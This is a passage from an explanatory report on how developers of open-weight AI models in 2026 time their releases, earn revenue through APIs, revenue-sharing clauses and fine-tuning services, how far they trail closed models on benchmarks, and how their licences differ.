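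Mistral opened Large 4 to paying API customers on 6 October and promised the weights for 27 October, according to *Europe’s Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China’s lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). It released the weights for free two days late, after three more weeks of training guided by customer feedback. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can do programming jobs by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41% over that period. The 28% is Mistral's own measurement. Early testers, whom Mistral described only as governments and enterprises, had asked for more control over how long the model reasons before answering, so Mistral added two shorter settings.

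Reflection AI, a New York start-up founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, presented Beam on 5 October and promised to release its weights within the month, according to Exame's *Beam, o "DeepSeek do Ocidente"* (2026). Beam has 501 billion weights, uses 23 billion at a time and works only with text. Reflection said it matched GLM-5.2, an older Z.ai model, while needing a third to a quarter of the computing power to run. A week later Beam still had no score on the Artificial Analysis index. Reflection published the weights on 16 October, along with recipes for the later stages of training, according to Deutscher's *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (2026). Mistral has since published a chart of Artificial Analysis results that it selected, in which its own model came first. In that chart, Beam scored 3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with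 6% for Muse Spark Open and 40% for GLM-5.3.

A developer that delays releasing its weights risks a rival releasing a model in the meantime. Reflection and Mistral had already announced their scores when Meta released the weights of a model that Lambert considered smarter than either of their models. Mistral's Large 4 preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index. Developers also need enough computers to benefit from a period of exclusive sales, and Moonshot didn't have enough when it launched Kimi K3.

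Customers also can't easily rely on a promise to release weights. Mozilla's chart of the leading models on 1 September has a separate label for models whose developers had promised the weights but not yet published them. A business that plans to fine-tune such a model on its own servers can test it through the API, but it can't start fine-tuning until the weights are published, and it has no remedy if the developer changes its mind.

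### Features and products around the model

Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 both read images, so neither company separates its tiers by image input. Meta separates its tiers partly through the products it builds around its models. Customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, but only subscribers to Muse Code, its programming tool, can use Wonder Full. That subscription costs $200 a month, according to NDTV Profit. Meta also plans to add Wonder to its Muse assistant, starting with subscribers. It promotes Wonder's ability to remember details about a user across conversations and bring them up when relevant.

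People who download Muse Spark Open get none of these products. They must supply their own computers and connect the model to their own data, and the model's documentation recommends that they add guardrails suited to their use. Mozilla notes that closed vendors also offer things corporate buyers ask for, including security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and a promise not to retain customers' data. A developer could therefore publish the same weights it uses in its paid product and still sell these services.

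Moonshot, Z.ai, Reflection and now Mistral have published their flagships and have no stronger model in reserve. They can't ask customers to pay for better weights, so they depend on services or on being first. They also have less to lose from openness. Mistral commissioned blind comparisons in which people judged computer code from two models. Its Large 4 won 64% of its comparisons with GLM-5.3 and with Kimi K3, 56% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 22% with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. A company in that position would struggle to charge Anthropic's prices for a closed model, but it can come first among open-weight models, which brings customers and publicity. This fits Qiu and colleagues' model, in which a developer gains less from openness when its product already sells well.

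### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to five months behind the best closed ones, meaning they take that long to reach the same level. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open model has been on average 8 points behind the best closed one, or about four months, according to Mozilla. On 1 September 2026 the gap was 5 points.

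The Artificial Analysis index also combines benchmarks, but the company runs the tests itself. It periodically revises the set of benchmarks, so scores from different versions are not comparable. On version 4.1.1, also on 1 September, closed models held the first four places and open models the next four. The best open model trailed the leader by three points.

Mozilla made its own estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can handle. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted separate trends to open and closed models and found a lag of 4.4 months. In this fit, the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla puts Anthropic's Claude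 Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which implies roughly 7 hours for an open model at the same moment.

In the same fit, open models double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about 11 months. That estimate is tentative, because Mozilla describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction and a few new releases could change either trend.

Hugging Face's autumn report gives a range of two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These estimates support one another less than they appear to, since each depends heavily on the same few leading models. They also average over large differences between tasks. An old test can no longer distinguish two models that both score near the top of it. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3 scored 21%.

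In other areas the closed models had a clear lead:

- **Professional work:** Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, in which graders compare work products. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5 about 63% of the time.
- **Software repairs:** Fable 5 scored 86.6 on FrontierSWE, which uses real software problems, and Kimi K3 scored 81.2.
- **Long documents:** Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts hidden in a text of a million tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%.

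Developers ran most of the benchmarks in Mozilla's comparison themselves, and the September figures are now out of date. Over the next six weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each released a stronger closed model, while in mid-October Lambert asked why Moonshot and Z.ai had released nothing since the summer. Mistral Large 4 improved on earlier open models at the end of October, but it remained well behind Opus 5.5 in Mistral's own comparisons. The gap between open and closed models had very probably widened since 1 September, though the next big Chinese release could narrow it again.

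### Why a smaller gap threatens the paid tier

Customers who pay extra for the best closed model are paying for its lead over open ones. In September Mozilla found the best open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Older open models are cheaper still. AIAIAI.FYI lists a million output tokens at $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Fable 5. With a four-month lag, a customer willing to wait can get roughly today's best performance for much less. The closed model's developer has those months to recover its training costs before it must cut its price or produce something better.

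A developer that keeps its own weights private can still face competition from open-weight models. Meta decides when to publish a Muse model, but it cannot control when Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model that competes with Wonder.

How much a customer loses by waiting depends on its work. Mozilla interprets the METR data as showing that both open and closed models can handle tasks shorter than about eight hours, that neither can handle tasks longer than about twelve, and that the closed lead matters in between. Newer closed models have probably raised the upper limit. The insurer wants claim letters turned into records, which takes a clerk minutes, well below either limit. Once an open model is good enough for that, a better closed model offers the insurer little except convenience. As models improve, open models become good enough for more kinds of work, even if they stay four months behind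 closed ones.

There are signs that customers are moving to open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek overtook Google by number of requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models with the most tokens that month were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of them. These figures leave out customers who deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a routing service are probably more willing than most to change models.

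In Mozilla's survey, only 17% of developers complained that open models perform too poorly, fewer than complained about computing costs, security or maintenance. Developers still took open models into production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla blames on the tools around open models. Half the developers used both kinds. A closed vendor can therefore lose much of its technical lead and still keep customers, as long as open models remain harder to run.

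The price difference may not last. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first list-price increase Mozilla recorded for an open model.

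## How does a company earn money from weights anyone can download?

Kimi K3 and Inkling are free to download, so their makers, Moonshot and Thinking Machines, have to charge for something the download doesn't include, such as the computers that run a model, the equipment and skill needed to fine-tune it, or permission to resell it. Moonshot sells access to K3 and wants a share of what other companies earn by doing the same. Thinking Machines charges for model training.

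### Selling access to the developer's own copy

A developer that has published its weights can still run the model itself and charge by the token. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If the insurer sent 5,000 claim letters a month, each with 3,000 tokens of text and instructions, and got back a 300-token record for each, it would pay about $68 a month. API income therefore depends on much heavier users, mostly companies whose software works through long tasks unattended. Such a task uses tens to hundreds of times as many tokens as a simple question, according to *免费的代价*, from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

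Z.ai, the Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, earned 825 million yuan from its API and developer platform in the first half of 2026, or 86.5% of its revenue. On 20 August it put an unnamed model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, free of charge, and the model topped the site's usage ranking on its first day. Six days later Z.ai identified it as GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. According to 钛媒体, the giveaway is a cheap way to reach developers, and the more places they encounter the model, the more of them eventually buy from Z.ai. But Z.ai had to pay for the computing behind 13 million free sessions.

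Moonshot can't expand its API so easily because it is short of chips. It had agreed to rent Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre for $150 million and to pay about half in advance, compared with the usual 15% or so. It reportedly cancelled the deal in November 2026, after the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The article relies on two unnamed sources, and Moonshot has not confirmed it.

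### Taking a share of other companies' sales

Under a permissive licence, a developer earns nothing from the hosting providers that serve the customers it can't. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business added Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, to its Bedrock service, along with models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Moonshot's licence did not then require hosts to make a deal with the company.

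K3's licence requires any company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to sign an agreement with Moonshot first. Webster and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, consider the threshold so low that it covers almost every cloud company that resells models. Companies that use K3 internally owe nothing, so the clause earns Moonshot money from hosting but not from customers like the insurer, which could fine-tune K3 on its own servers.

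Smaller hosts accepted this quickly. More than ten companies offered K3 by the end of August, including Together AI, Fireworks, Modal and DigitalOcean. Several run the model on their own chips instead of passing requests on to Moonshot. Moonshot gave some of them technical support as well as permission to host the model. 华尔街见闻 reports that some smaller cloud companies have agreed to share revenue. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced such an agreement in July.

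In late August Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed people who called the talks early and uncertain. The industry had regarded 20% as the ceiling, according to 钛媒体. The companies had not settled which revenue to count, what usage data Moonshot could see, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. These questions are harder for large clouds than for small hosts because large clouds sell yearly contracts that bundle many products at a discount, and have promised to protect their customers' data.

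Amazon opened K3 to all Bedrock customers on 18 September, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*. Three days later, the Chinese business news service Yicai reported that revenue sharing with overseas clouds had taken effect, with payments based on usage, and that Alibaba's cloud had a similar arrangement (吕, 2026, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*). Yicai gives no percentage and presents the terms as its own reporting, not as a statement from Amazon.

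Microsoft's customers could already get K3 in July through Fireworks, which sells on Microsoft's Foundry platform (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). On 5 November Microsoft (2026) announced that a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was coming to Foundry. Baseten, another host, also began selling K3 there that month, with Microsoft handling the billing. Google is not part of either announcement. Moonshot's models are therefore on two of the three big American clouds, but none of these reports confirms that anyone pays Moonshot 30%.

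The contracts also give the American government something to block. Webster and Xu point out that a court might treat a host's download of weights as a transfer of information, which the government has limited power to forbid. A revenue-sharing contract with a Chinese company is clearly a transaction, and officials could ban it or put Moonshot on a sanctions list. American hosts would then have to stop paying Moonshot, and under K3's licence they could no longer lawfully sell access to the model.

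### What 30% would cost a host

At a 30% revenue share, a host that sold $10 million of K3 access a month would owe Moonshot $3 million a month. If it sold the same amount of access to a model under Apache 2.0, it would owe the developer nothing.

Whether the host can afford the fee depends on what it spends on chips, electricity and staff. The table shows the monthly result for different assumed running costs, and compares Moonshot's fee with the profit Moonshot would make by serving the same customers itself at the same cost.

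| Running cost per month | Host's profit under Apache 2.0 | Host's profit after a 30% share | Moonshot's fee | Moonshot's profit if it served the customers itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $5m | $2m | $3m | $5m |
| $6m | $4m | $1m | $3m | $4m |
| $7m | $3m | $0 | $3m | $3m |
| $8m | $2m | −$1m | $3m | $2m |

If running costs are below 70% of sales, Moonshot would earn more by serving the customers itself, provided it had the chips. If costs are above 70%, Moonshot would prefer the fee, but the host would lose money on every sale. Moonshot lacks chips, so it has reason to take the fee even when costs are below 70%.

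The fee also protects Moonshot's own API from cheaper competitors. A host that spends $1 to produce some tokens profits at any price above $1 under Apache 2.0, but must charge at least $1.43 to break even if it owes Moonshot 30% of its revenue. Together and Modal sell K3 at roughly Moonshot's own prices, although their costs presumably differ. 华尔街见闻 calls this unusual for an open-weight model but reports no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices.

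The developer in Xu and colleagues' game collects a fee on all use of its model, even when the model is fully open. K3's licence brings Moonshot closer to that position than an Apache licence would, but only for customers who use a host.

The definition of revenue can matter as much as the percentage. Suppose a cloud company sells K3 to a bank as part of a larger contract at a 40% discount. If the cloud company's agreement with Moonshot counts the list price, $10 million of use brings Moonshot $3 million, but if it counts what the bank paid, Moonshot gets $1.8 million. Falling prices also reduce the fee. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 per million tokens for K3.1 Pro, released in October, a third less than for K3, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026). If hosts cut their K3 prices by as much and sold the same number of tokens, the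 $3 million would become $2 million.

Hosts can also offer other developers' models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is under the MIT licence, and Tencent, the Chinese internet group, released its Hy4 preview under Apache 2.0, so a host can build a large business on either without paying the developer. 华尔街见闻 therefore treats 30% as the most a developer can ask while it leads, and expects the developer's bargaining power to fall once a cheaper model catches up. Alibaba is reportedly considering revenue sharing for large commercial users of Qwen. If more developers of strong models adopt revenue sharing, hosts will have fewer free alternatives.

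### Charging for the training

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July 2026 under Apache 2.0. Any company may host Inkling, adapt it and sell the result without paying. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that the startup does not aim to make money from the model. The company earns its revenue from Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models.

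Companies want such a service because the models are so large. Inkling has 975 billion weights. Running it at full precision takes about two terabytes of GPU memory, or 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a compressed version needs eight, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, and most companies would use the chips for only a few days at a time.

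With Tinker, the customer's engineer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program sends batches of examples to Thinking Machines, whose chips use them to train an adapter. The engineer decides what counts as an error, which examples to use and when to stop. The base model doesn't change, so Thinking Machines can train adapters for many customers on the same copy. The price depends on the model and the number of tokens processed.

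When training ends, the customer can download the adapter and run it with the public base model on its own machines or through another host. Tinker manages the fine-tuning until the download, after which the customer controls the fine-tuned model as fully as if it had done the training itself.

Because customers can leave, Tinker is easier to sell but harder to profit from. If the insurer trained with three passes over 20,000 letters and records of 1,300 tokens each, Tinker would process 78 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the insurer would pay $780, and it might not train again for a year. A company that rents out the finished model gets paid every month. Thinking Machines needs customers who retrain often or use reinforcement learning, which takes many more tokens because the model attempts tasks many times and learns from scored results.

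Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, is the best-known customer. In a joint project, researchers used Tinker to fine-tune an open model on specialised financial data. The fine-tuned model scored 84.7% on tests of financial reasoning, beating leading closed models at less than a tenth of the cost, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). Both parties had an interest in a good result, and one project can't show how often fine-tuning works this well. SiliconANGLE doesn't identify the open model as Inkling. Thinking Machines can charge for work on other developers' models, so Inkling mainly serves to attract customers to Tinker.

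Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argues that each customisation makes it more expensive for a company to change its base model. This is the learning-based lock-in of Xu and colleagues' game, but here it ties the customer to Inkling and not to Tinker, because any company can build a rival training service around the same weights. The complement argument therefore works for Thinking Machines only if Tinker remains better or cheaper than such rivals. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company is already training stronger models and may not publish all of them, so it could still adopt Meta's two-tier arrangement.

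### Private contracts and customers who trade up

Some customers want a developer to adapt a model for them. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, commissioned an Arabic model from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. MiniMax started from its open-weight M3 model and continued training it on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. HUMAIN released the Arabic model in September 2026. In a comparison it ran itself, HUMAIN reported that the model averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic tests, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

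MiniMax's published weights served as a sample of its work, which HUMAIN could have tested before signing. Moonshot has also started selling help with deployment. It recently formed a team of engineers to work with clients such as AsiaInfo and Kingsoft Cloud, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026*. Mistral offers organisations a service called Forge for training models on their own data. Contracts like these don't depend on keeping the weights secret, because the customer is paying for skilled people. But this business grows slowly, since each new customer needs more of those people's time, whereas an API can serve another customer with the same software.

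A developer that also sells a closed model hopes that some users of the free model will later pay for the better one. A programmer might build a tool on Muse Spark Open, learn how Meta's models respond to instructions, and switch to Muse Wonder when the tool has to do harder work. Alibaba kept its most advanced Qwen models on its own cloud, and Webster and Xu suggest it hoped to earn revenue and get customers used to the platform.

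It is hard to tell how often a free download leads to a paid sale. The revenue figures developers publish combine customers who began with downloaded weights and those who did not. A free model also takes some sales from the paid one, and a developer would have to subtract those losses to know what the free model had earned.

### Does it pay?

Several developers of open-weight models reported rapid growth in 2026. The table lists the main figures and who vouches for each one. "Annualised" revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

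| Company | Figure | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Annualised revenue of $300m in June and over $1bn in August | Unnamed people, on what Moonshot told investors |
| Moonshot | Target of $2bn annualised by the end of 2026 | Unnamed people, on an internal forecast |
| Z.ai | Annualised revenue of $1bn in July and $1.6bn in August | Press reports, with no source named |
| Z.ai | 825m yuan from its API and platform in the first half of 2026 | Half-year figure from a listed company, which Hong Kong does not require an auditor to check |
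| MiniMax | Annualised revenue of $800m in August | The company |

Annualised figures make a fast-growing company look larger than its accounts do. Z.ai's API income implies total revenue of about 950 million yuan for the first half of the year, or roughly $135 million at seven yuan to the dollar. An annualised $1.6 billion is about $133 million a month. If both figures are right, Z.ai took in about as much in August as it did from January to June. Strong demand in one month doesn't show that the demand will last a year.

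The three companies' August figures add up to $3.4 billion. By the middle of the year, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $40 billion and Anthropic's $65 billion, according to NDTV Profit. All of these figures are sales, not profits. Citing reporting by the New York Times, the South Korean newspaper Herald Business says prices in the Chinese market are so low that losses can grow with the number of users.

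Moonshot earned most of its August revenue by selling its own services. Its annualised revenue had passed $300 million in June, before it released K3, and the API accounted for over 70% of its income. K3 then drew subscribers and API customers while the big American clouds had not agreed to share any revenue. If hosts gave Moonshot 30% of their sales of its models, they would need to sell $3.3 billion a year to add $1 billion to its revenue.

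In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. Moonshot had not publicly responded when NDTV Profit reported the claim. If the accusation is true, some of the income credited to Kimi came from reselling a closed model.

Usage has grown even faster than revenue. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Like OpenRouter's figures, these leave out direct customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, who would lower the open-weight share. They also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, which would raise it. A few heavy users could also change the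 share substantially.

A share of tokens is also different from a share of spending. Suppose every open-weight token cost $4.40 per million, the output price of GLM-5.2, and every closed one cost $50, the output price of Claude Fable 5. With 56% of the tokens, open-weight models would account for about 10% of spending. Most closed models cost less than Fable 5, so the real share is probably higher, but still well below 56%. Some tokens bring in no money, as when Ox Alpha led OpenRouter's ranking while Z.ai was giving it away.

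Much of the money also goes to companies that host or route models they did not train. Hugging Face charges $22 an hour to run a compressed version of Inkling-Small, a smaller model in the Inkling family, or about $15,800 for 30 days of continuous use. Baseten says it is valued at $13 billion. In August the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, reportedly for $7.5 billion, and in September Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face.

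A senior analyst at Counterpoint Research, quoted in Herald Business, thinks openness is a powerful way to distribute a model but not a complete business. In her view, a stock market listing can pay for the next round of training but can't replace steady revenue. The figures support her view of distribution more firmly than her doubts about the business. Moonshot became known outside China through open weights. Its first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. Z.ai and Moonshot have since used the attention from open weights to build sizeable sales of access to their models, which customers could have bought elsewhere or set up themselves.

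Neither company has shown that such sales cover the cost of training the next model, and both depend on investors. Moonshot was raising money in September at a valuation of $50 billion, about fifty times its annualised revenue, ahead of a planned listing in Hong Kong. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had released a product. A developer with that much funding can give a model away for several years before it needs the income from Tinker, or from a 30% share, to pay for the next one.

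## What do the licences let a customer do?

A licence is a legal text that comes with a model's weights and sets the conditions on which other people may use, change, share and sell them. A clause in K3's licence lets Moonshot ask hosting providers for a share of the revenue they earn from the model. Apache 2.0, which covers Inkling, has no such clause.

Licence terms differ from model to model, even within one company, so a customer has to read the licence for the exact model it plans to download. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) compares eight developers' terms and lists several developers that put one model under a standard software licence and another under stricter terms of their own. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, then wrote a new licence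 for Muse Spark Open two months later. MiniMax once used separate licences for a single model's weights and code.

### Permissive licences

The MIT licence and Apache 2.0 are software licences that predate open-weight language models. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the work, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 grants much the same rights and makes them irrevocable. It also prevents contributors from suing users for patent infringement over what they contributed, but a user who files a patent lawsuit over the work loses this protection.

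Neither licence sets a size limit, requires customers to display the model's name, or bans them from using its output to train a competitor. The insurer could fine-tune such a model on its claim letters, keep the derivative secret, sell it to other insurers, or rent out access to it. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Mistral 3 family are available on these terms. NVIDIA (2026) wrote its own, similar agreement, which allows commercial use and derivatives and under which NVIDIA makes no claim to the model's outputs.

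Permissive licences don't list forbidden uses. Using an MIT-licensed model to commit fraud is still a crime, but it doesn't breach the licence.

### Llama's licence

Several other developers now use custom licences modelled on Meta's Llama licence. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the model royalty-free, subject to several conditions.

A company must ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. A start-up that passes 700 million later doesn't fall under this rule. Anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, must display "Built with Llama". A company may use Llama's outputs to train another model, but if it distributes that model, the name must begin with "Llama". The 2023 licence for Llama 2, which Oracle's *Licensing Information User Manual MySQL HeatWave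 9.4.0 Commercial* reproduces, was stricter on this point and barred customers from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model.

Some licences also restrict use by location. Under Meta's use policy for Llama 4, companies based in the European Union get no licence to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A French bank therefore can't lawfully download and fine-tune one, though its staff may use a product that someone else has built on it. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-A13B doesn't apply at all in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

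### Kimi K3's hosting clause and display clause

Moonshot AI based K3's licence on the MIT text and added two clauses that are easy to confuse because both include a $20 million figure.

The **hosting clause** applies to a company if it or any of its affiliates sells "Model as a Service", which Moonshot defines as giving outsiders access to a model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million from any source over any consecutive 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative "for any commercial purpose". A large cloud company that resells other models would therefore need an agreement even to put K3 in its customer-support chatbot. It also can't avoid the clause by fine-tuning K3 slightly and selling access to the result.

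The **display clause** covers any commercial product that uses K3 and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The product's interface must prominently show the name "Kimi K3", but the company doesn't have to pay or ask permission. The Indian Express points out that companies often hide which model their product runs on, and this clause would make them disclose it. Kimi K2's licence had only a display clause. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, calls K2's altered MIT licence "janky", but credits Moonshot with describing K3 as open-weight and never as open source.

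Two exemptions apply to both clauses. Companies of any size may use K3 internally, as long as nobody outside the company gets the model, its outputs or its capabilities. They may also use K3 through Moonshot's own products or through hosts that Moonshot has certified.

### Muse Spark Open and the disputed $20 million

The Muse Model License combines most of the restrictions that earlier custom licences used separately. According to Lambert, it requires products to display "Built with Muse", sets a revenue threshold, and binds users to an acceptable use policy. It applies these terms to derivatives and the model's outputs, but allows internal research and internal applications.

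Reports conflict on the revenue threshold above which a company must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before selling access to the model or its derivatives' outputs through an API or a hosted service. Lambert puts it at more than $20 million a month across a company's whole business. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives $20 million in gross revenue over the previous 12 months, counting affiliates. A company that earns between $20 million and $240 million a year would be above the second threshold but below the first.

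The 12-month figure is very probably right. Financial Express describes the clause in detail, and its description closely matches K3's hosting clause. Lambert mentions the figure in a one-line summary and compares it with other developers' revenue-share terms. K3's version of those terms uses a 12-month period, while its display clause uses $20 million a month, so he may have combined the two. A host in the disputed range would be wise to assume that it needs a licence.

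The table compares the main terms.

| Licence | Use and fine-tuning inside a company | Sharing the weights | Selling access to others | Outputs | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Free | Free, with notices | Free | No limits | None |
| Llama 4 | Free, except for the largest companies and, for multimodal models, EU ones | Allowed, under Meta's terms | Same terms as other uses | May train other models, which must carry the Llama name if distributed | "Built with Llama" |
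| Kimi K3 | Free | Free, with notices | Agreement needed above $20m over 12 months | No limits | "Kimi K3" on very large products |
| Muse Model License | Free, within the use policy | Allowed, under Meta's terms | Separate licence needed above $20m, very probably over 12 months | Licence terms carry over | "Built with Muse" |

### Research licences and private contracts

Some developers publish weights for research and charge for commercial use. Mistral introduced its Non-Production License in May 2024 with Codestral, a coding model. Under that licence, customers may experiment with a model but may not supply it, or a derivative, as part of a commercial activity. For that they need a paid licence, which Mistral can refuse. Mistral's Research License is stricter and bars a company's employees from any use in the course of its business. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has also used research-only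 terms.

These licences suit a developer that wants outsiders to test its model without losing paying customers. The insurer could only try out such a model for free, since processing real claims would require a commercial licence. Mistral has since used these licences less, and in December 2025 it released Mistral 3, including the flagship Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0. Models it released under the older licences are still restricted.

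When the public can't download a model's weights, what a customer may do with them depends on the contract. These contracts are usually confidential, but Scale (2024) published terms, in force until November 2025, under which customers could download a model that Scale had fine-tuned on their data. The customer owned the fine-tuned model, subject to Scale's rights in the base model and any restrictions attached to that base model. If Scale had started from a Llama model, Meta's conditions would have applied to the downloaded model.

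A customer should read beyond the ownership clause. Under the same terms, customers on the pay-as-you-go tier of one Scale product agreed that Scale could publicly display the material they entered and that other users could use it for any purpose. A bank that uploaded loan files on that tier would have given up the privacy it wanted from a private model.

### A bank, a software firm and a cloud company

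Three imaginary companies show how the terms work. A bank with $2 billion in annual revenue fine-tunes a model to summarise loan files for its own staff. A software firm builds a model into a claims-handling tool that earns $25 million a month from insurers. A cloud company with $50 million in annual revenue sells access to many models through an API.

| Company | Apache 2.0 | Kimi K3 | Muse Model License |
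|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, own staff only | No conditions | Exempt as internal use | Free, within the use policy |
| Software firm | Must include the licence and notices if it ships the weights | Must display "Kimi K3" | Must display "Built with Muse"; may need a separate licence |
| Cloud company | No permission needed | Agreement with Moonshot needed | Separate licence from Meta needed |

The bank has the easiest position, but even without changing the model, it could lose K3's internal-use exemption if staff start sending K3's summaries to borrowers, because outsiders would then receive the model's outputs. The bank still wouldn't need an agreement, because it doesn't sell access to models. But if its lending business takes in more than $20 million a month, Moonshot could argue that the display clause requires the bank to show borrowers the name "Kimi K3". If another company in the same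 group sold access to models, the hosting clause could apply as well.

Whether the software firm needs an agreement depends on how much control it gives its customers. K3's definition of hosting excludes products in which the model works only within particular features, so a tool that turns letters into claim records doesn't count. If the firm lets insurers write their own instructions or upload letters for further fine-tuning, it may be giving them "meaningful control", and with $300 million in annual revenue it would then need an agreement. The licence doesn't specify where a feature ends and a hosted model begins. The firm could avoid the question, and the display clause, by using K3 through a certified host, but it would no longer hold the weights itself.

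Under the Muse licence, it is unclear whether the firm needs the separate licence. Financial Express says the threshold limits selling access or outputs through an API or hosted service, which may or may not cover a finished tool. Lambert says it applies to any large company that deploys the model.

The cloud company's $50 million a year is about $4.2 million a month, so it needs a licence on the 12-month reading of Meta's threshold but not on Lambert's. Under Apache 2.0, it can start selling immediately.

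### What acceptable use policies forbid

An acceptable use policy is the part of a licence that lists forbidden uses. Meta's policy for Llama 4 covers, among other things, crime, weapons, malicious software, fraud, and practising medicine or law without a licence. Tencent's policy for Hunyuan-A13B restricts ordinary businesses too, because it prohibits high-stakes automated decisions that affect people's rights or wellbeing, including decisions about credit, insurance, employment and housing. An insurer could use that model to summarise a claim but not to reject one automatically.

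K3's licence has no list of banned uses and requires only that users obey the law, so harmful but lawful uses don't breach it. A developer that adds such a list can't call its model open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires licences to allow use for any purpose.

Meta can't see what customers do with downloaded weights, so it asks the public to report violations of the Llama 4 policy, and provides a page for problems with the model and a form for risky output. Meta therefore depends on somebody noticing a harmful use, recognising that Llama was involved, and reporting it. A business that misuses a model in public might get caught that way, but someone who uses one to write fraudulent emails on a private computer probably won't.

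Even if the developer discovers a breach, it can only demand that the customer stop, or sue. Ending the licence makes further use unlawful but doesn't disable the customer's copy of the weights. The threat of legal action may be enough to stop a company with money and a reputation to protect, but not an anonymous user, or one in a country where the developer can't bring a case. Use policies are easiest to enforce where a hosting provider runs the fine-tuned model and can cut the customer off.

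Limits on the use of outputs are even harder to enforce. Anthropic and American officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic can look for suspicious patterns in the requests it receives, but Meta doesn't receive the requests sent to a downloaded copy of Muse Spark Open.

### Does anyone obey these licences?

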